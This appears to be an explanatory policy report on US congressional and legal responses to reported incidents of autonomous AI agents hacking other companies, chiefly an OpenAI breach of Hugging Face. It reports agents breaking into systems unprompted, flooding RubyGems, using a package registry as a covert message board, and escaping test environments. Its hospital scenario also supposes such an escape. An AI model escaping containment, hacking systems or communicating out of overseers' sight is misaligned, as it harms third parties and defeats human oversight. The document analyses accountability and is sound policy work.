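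Disagreement over preempting state laws could keep a bill from getting the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Commerce Committee in January, published her own framework on 7 October. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes continuous testing by government and independent experts, with audits to verify safeguards before a model's release. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement before release. Democrats will have 56 seats, so a bill Cantwell approves would still need at least four Republican votes, and many Republicans want a single national standard. In the House, Lieu has said he would reject a federal limit on how strict state laws can be, and he was drafting his own testing and auditing bill that would set a federal minimum.

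Trump could veto any bill that passes. If every Democrat voted to override him and nobody was absent, an override would still need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. It is unclear whether he would veto a bill. He rejected new guardrails in September but later signed an accord that includes outside audits, and a bill that wrote those audits into law might appeal to him. The FRONTIER Act's limits on presidential power probably would not, because he has boasted of his "tremendous" power over AI companies and the act would take some of it away.

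## Investigations and liability for AI agents

Most of those bills would have the government examine a model or a company's precautions before anything goes wrong. Josh Hawley has also sought to investigate what companies did after something goes wrong, and then make them pay. The investigation matters because anyone who sues or prosecutes a developer has to show what the company knew about its agents and how it tried to contain them, and most of that evidence is in the company's own records.

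### The inquiry into OpenAI

In a September letter, Hawley asked Sam Altman 16 questions and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer. He wrote that Americans deserved to know the details of the Hugging Face breach and of "other incidents of AI models going rogue", Scripps News reported. OpenAI had already admitted his main allegation, that its system had broken into another company on its own.

Nate Evans, a spokesman for OpenAI, responded that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. His response gave Hawley no information that wasn't already public. If OpenAI later answered the 16 questions, neither side appears to have published the answers. Hawley also does not appear to have released any documents or findings by early December. A senator's letter, unlike a subpoena, does not legally require a company to answer.

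The inquiry would be most useful if it established when OpenAI first had reason to worry. In May 2026 attackers flooded RubyGems, a registry where programmers share software, with hundreds of packages, forcing it to stop accepting new users. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI said it was investigating.

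Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gave a similar account to a Congressional Internet Caucus panel on 13 October. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI's agents had used a software package manager as a message board during a training run between May and July, and had then attacked Hugging Face. The July breach is much harder to excuse if OpenAI's staff saw any of this in May or June. Otherwise, the company's monitoring was worse than its one-week delay in July suggests.

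### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee belongs to a committee chaired by Rand Paul, who had blocked the kill switch bill two weeks earlier. The hearing's full title was "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026). Hawley said he had invited Altman and Altman had declined. OpenAI pointed out that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

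The five witnesses, none of whom worked for an AI developer, were Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing group Apollo Research, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity company Dragos, and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project wrote the *AI 2027* scenario that JD Vance had read.

Painter said that agents could do tasks that take human experts days, and that they did so much work so quickly that people often could not supervise them in detail. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that companies therefore used AI systems to watch other AI systems. Painter asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. Hobbhahn wanted evaluations to be mandatory during development and internal use, and wanted companies to preserve an agent's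 "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works. These records might help a company catch a rogue agent early, and would be the best evidence in a later lawsuit.

Hawley repeated his rule that "if you break it, you pay for it", which he said every American company that makes a product already follows. He was promoting new legislation that he had described in the *Washington Post* the day before. The other Republicans showed less interest in who should pay. Rick Scott said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life", and Joni Ernst talked about police and military uses of the technology. Ashley Moody of Florida asked about incident reporting and transparency but focused on fraud and harm to children.

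Richard Blumenthal said that companies that had signed the White House's "morally binding" accord could stop feeling morally bound. The senators did not agree on what to do next.

### Who would be liable under the Hawley-Murphy bill

On 1 October Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and treats the operator, who runs an agent, separately from the developer, who makes it. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes three main provisions:

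- The hacking law would apply to an operator that knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly" causes hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit a hacking offence.

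In criminal law, recklessness usually means being aware of a serious risk and ignoring it. A court can't examine an AI agent's state of mind, so the recklessness presumably has to be the operator's. MeriTalk quoted Hawley as explaining that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

"Reason to know" is easier to prove than actual knowledge. It would cover a developer that never checked whether its agent could hack, if a sensible company would have checked. Many civil claims use that standard, but it is a low standard for a crime. Murphy said the bill would make the heads of AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". Hawley described a narrower basis for prosecution in his *Post* article, under which the company must actually know that its agents are capable of crime.

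Neither standard is as strict as Hawley's slogan, "if you break it, you pay for it", because a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing under these provisions, however much damage its agent did. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability, which is much closer to the slogan because it makes developers pay without any proof that they were careless.

The word "reasonable" also gives Hawley a practical reason to keep the companies from writing the rules. Courts often judge whether a business acted reasonably by comparing it with others in its industry. If the leading developers agreed on a weak safety standard, each could later cite that standard as proof of reasonable care.

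An operator and a developer could both be liable for the same attack. For example, a retailer might tell an agent to get a competitor's prices by any means, and the agent might break into the competitor's database because its developer had given it no safeguards against hacking. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers now tells business customers in its contracts that they are "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The competitor could still sue the provider because it never signed that contract, but the clause might determine whether the provider or the retailer ultimately pays.

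RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece, compares the bill to making a carmaker pay when robbers use its car to get away. This is a good objection when a person directs the agent to commit the crime, especially if the person got around the developer's precautions. The comparison fits the attack on Hugging Face less well, because nobody directed that attack.

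RedState doubted that the bill would advance so late in this Congress. Crowell & Moring lists it among the proposals that may matter in the next Congress, along with Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would also create a right to sue over hacking by AI agents.

### An example: a break-in at a hospital

Suppose a developer is testing how well a new agent finds software flaws. The agent escapes the test environment, enters a hospital's network with a password it found online, and crashes the emergency room's records system for a day. No patient is harmed, but the hospital spends $300,000 on repairs. The developer is also the operator because it ran the agent itself.

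| Legal route | What the hospital or a prosecutor must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The bill, against the company as developer | It knew or had reason to know the agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | Deciding what was reasonable |
| The bill, against the company as operator | It knowingly ran the agent, and probably that it ignored a serious risk | Proving what staff thought before the test |
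| Prosecution under present hacking law | It knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized | No employee knew about the break-in |
| Hospital's lawsuit under present hacking law | Intentional access without authorization, and at least $5,000 in loss | Intent |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury the law recognizes, and a causal link between them | Whether a purely financial loss counts |
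| Product liability | The agent was a product, and was defective or lacked adequate warnings | The company had not sold it to anyone |

Current hacking law fits AI agents badly because Congress wrote it for people who intend to break in. Leonard Bailey, who once ran the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, said he would not be looking at a charge under the current law, according to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, thought that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it hadn't known the risk, because after several incidents every developer knows. But the law seems to require knowing that a particular agent is breaking into, say, a hospital, not just that agents sometimes break into computers.

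A federal appeals court made a related point that summer in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose agent shops for its users. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court held that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the hacking law. In the hospital case, it would be hard to identify that person. Prosecutors did convict Robert Morris, whose program spread out of control in 1988 and crashed much of the early internet. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas the developer in the example meant its agent to stay inside the test.

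Ohm told the senators that if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the breach, the result would read like an indictment containing a confession. He was right about the conduct, but the substitution also adds the missing element of knowledge, because an employee who did those things would have known what he was doing.

Under the bill, the hospital would not have to prove intent in its claim against the developer. It could easily show that the company had reason to know the agent could hack, since the company was testing that skill. The dispute would be about safeguards. Techdirt notes that OpenAI's agents escaped through a "zero-day", a flaw nobody had yet had a chance to fix. The company could argue that no reasonable precaution would have stopped such an escape. The hospital could answer that someone should have been watching closely enough to notice it within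 hours. The hospital would have an easier case if the agent had escaped through a configuration mistake, as Claude did.

The bill would change criminal law more than civil law. The hospital can already sue for negligence without proving intent, although American courts are often reluctant to award damages for carelessness that costs a stranger only money. That reluctance would mostly not apply if a patient had died because doctors could not see her records.

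### Whether existing law is enough

David Sacks has cited product liability as a reason not to create a new approval process for models, and Vance wants to try liability before adding regulation. Courts have begun to accept product liability claims against AI companies. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let one against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward.

Product liability, however, generally applies to things that a company sells or distributes. OpenAI has said that the attack on Hugging Face was driven mainly by a research model that only its own staff could use. Sacks's preferred remedy therefore fits customers harmed by a chatbot much better than strangers harmed by an unreleased model. An earlier bill by Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's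 *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The bill would settle whether software counts as a product, but it might not help someone harmed by a model that nobody had bought.

Two lawsuits against OpenAI rely on state laws instead. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued in California on 29 September under the state's computer access law. It is asking the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission and is not seeking money, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

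James Uthmeier, Florida's Republican attorney general, has sued OpenAI and Altman personally. Among other things, he wants to bar the company from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", Dickinson Wright reports. If he won, OpenAI would need outside approval before building a model, which is what Sacks wanted to avoid. The requirement would apply only to OpenAI, and a judge would have imposed it without a vote by any legislature.

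### When the harm is too large

Liability appeals to many Republicans because it requires no new agency or licence. The draft statute *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) proposed relying on the common law (the rules judges develop case by case) rather than a "patchwork of precautionary AI regulations".

Liability also has practical advantages over the bills to test models. Developers know their own systems better than any official does, so they are well placed to find the cheapest effective precautions. And a court can hold a company responsible for a model that falls below the computing thresholds in the FRONTIER Act.

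But the threat of having to pay damages may not be enough to prevent the largest harms, because a company can lose only what it has. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion. If a safeguard removed the risk for $30 billion, it would be well worth the cost to the public, but shareholders would lose money on it. The threat of prison might still deter the executives, but only if they believed the danger was real.

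Liability also depends on identifying whose agent did the damage. The RubyGems researchers had package names as clues, but a more careful agent might not leave any. The Congressional Internet Caucus panel also raised the problem that several people may have modified an open model before it causes harm.

The prospect of lawsuits may even make companies more secretive. OpenAI published a long account of its agents' conduct, and a law professor then described it to the Senate as close to a confession. The next company's lawyers may advise it to publish less. Congress could counter this by requiring reports, as the FRONTIER Act would, so that companies would also face a penalty for not disclosing.

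Court orders could in principle prevent harm that money can't undo. The Hawley-Murphy bill would let attorneys general seek such orders, but they would first have to learn of the danger. Courts could also award far more than the actual damage when an incident could easily have been much worse. The Hugging Face breach did little damage, so ordinary compensation for it would be a minor expense for a company of OpenAI's size.

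The panel discussed compulsory insurance, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Under that law, reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, and their total liability is capped. An insurer that may have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect its clients and charge careless ones more. But Keith reports that the experts warned AI risks would be hard to price, because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share weaknesses. A shared flaw could lead to many large claims at once.

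If AI developers had to be insured, someone would still have to judge their models in advance. Insurers would in effect issue licences, because a developer that no insurer would cover could not operate. Republicans who distrust federal agencies might prefer a private company in that role. But the nuclear industry has both insurance and a federal regulator, and Lindsey Graham was thinking of the regulator when he compared AI to nuclear power in 2023.
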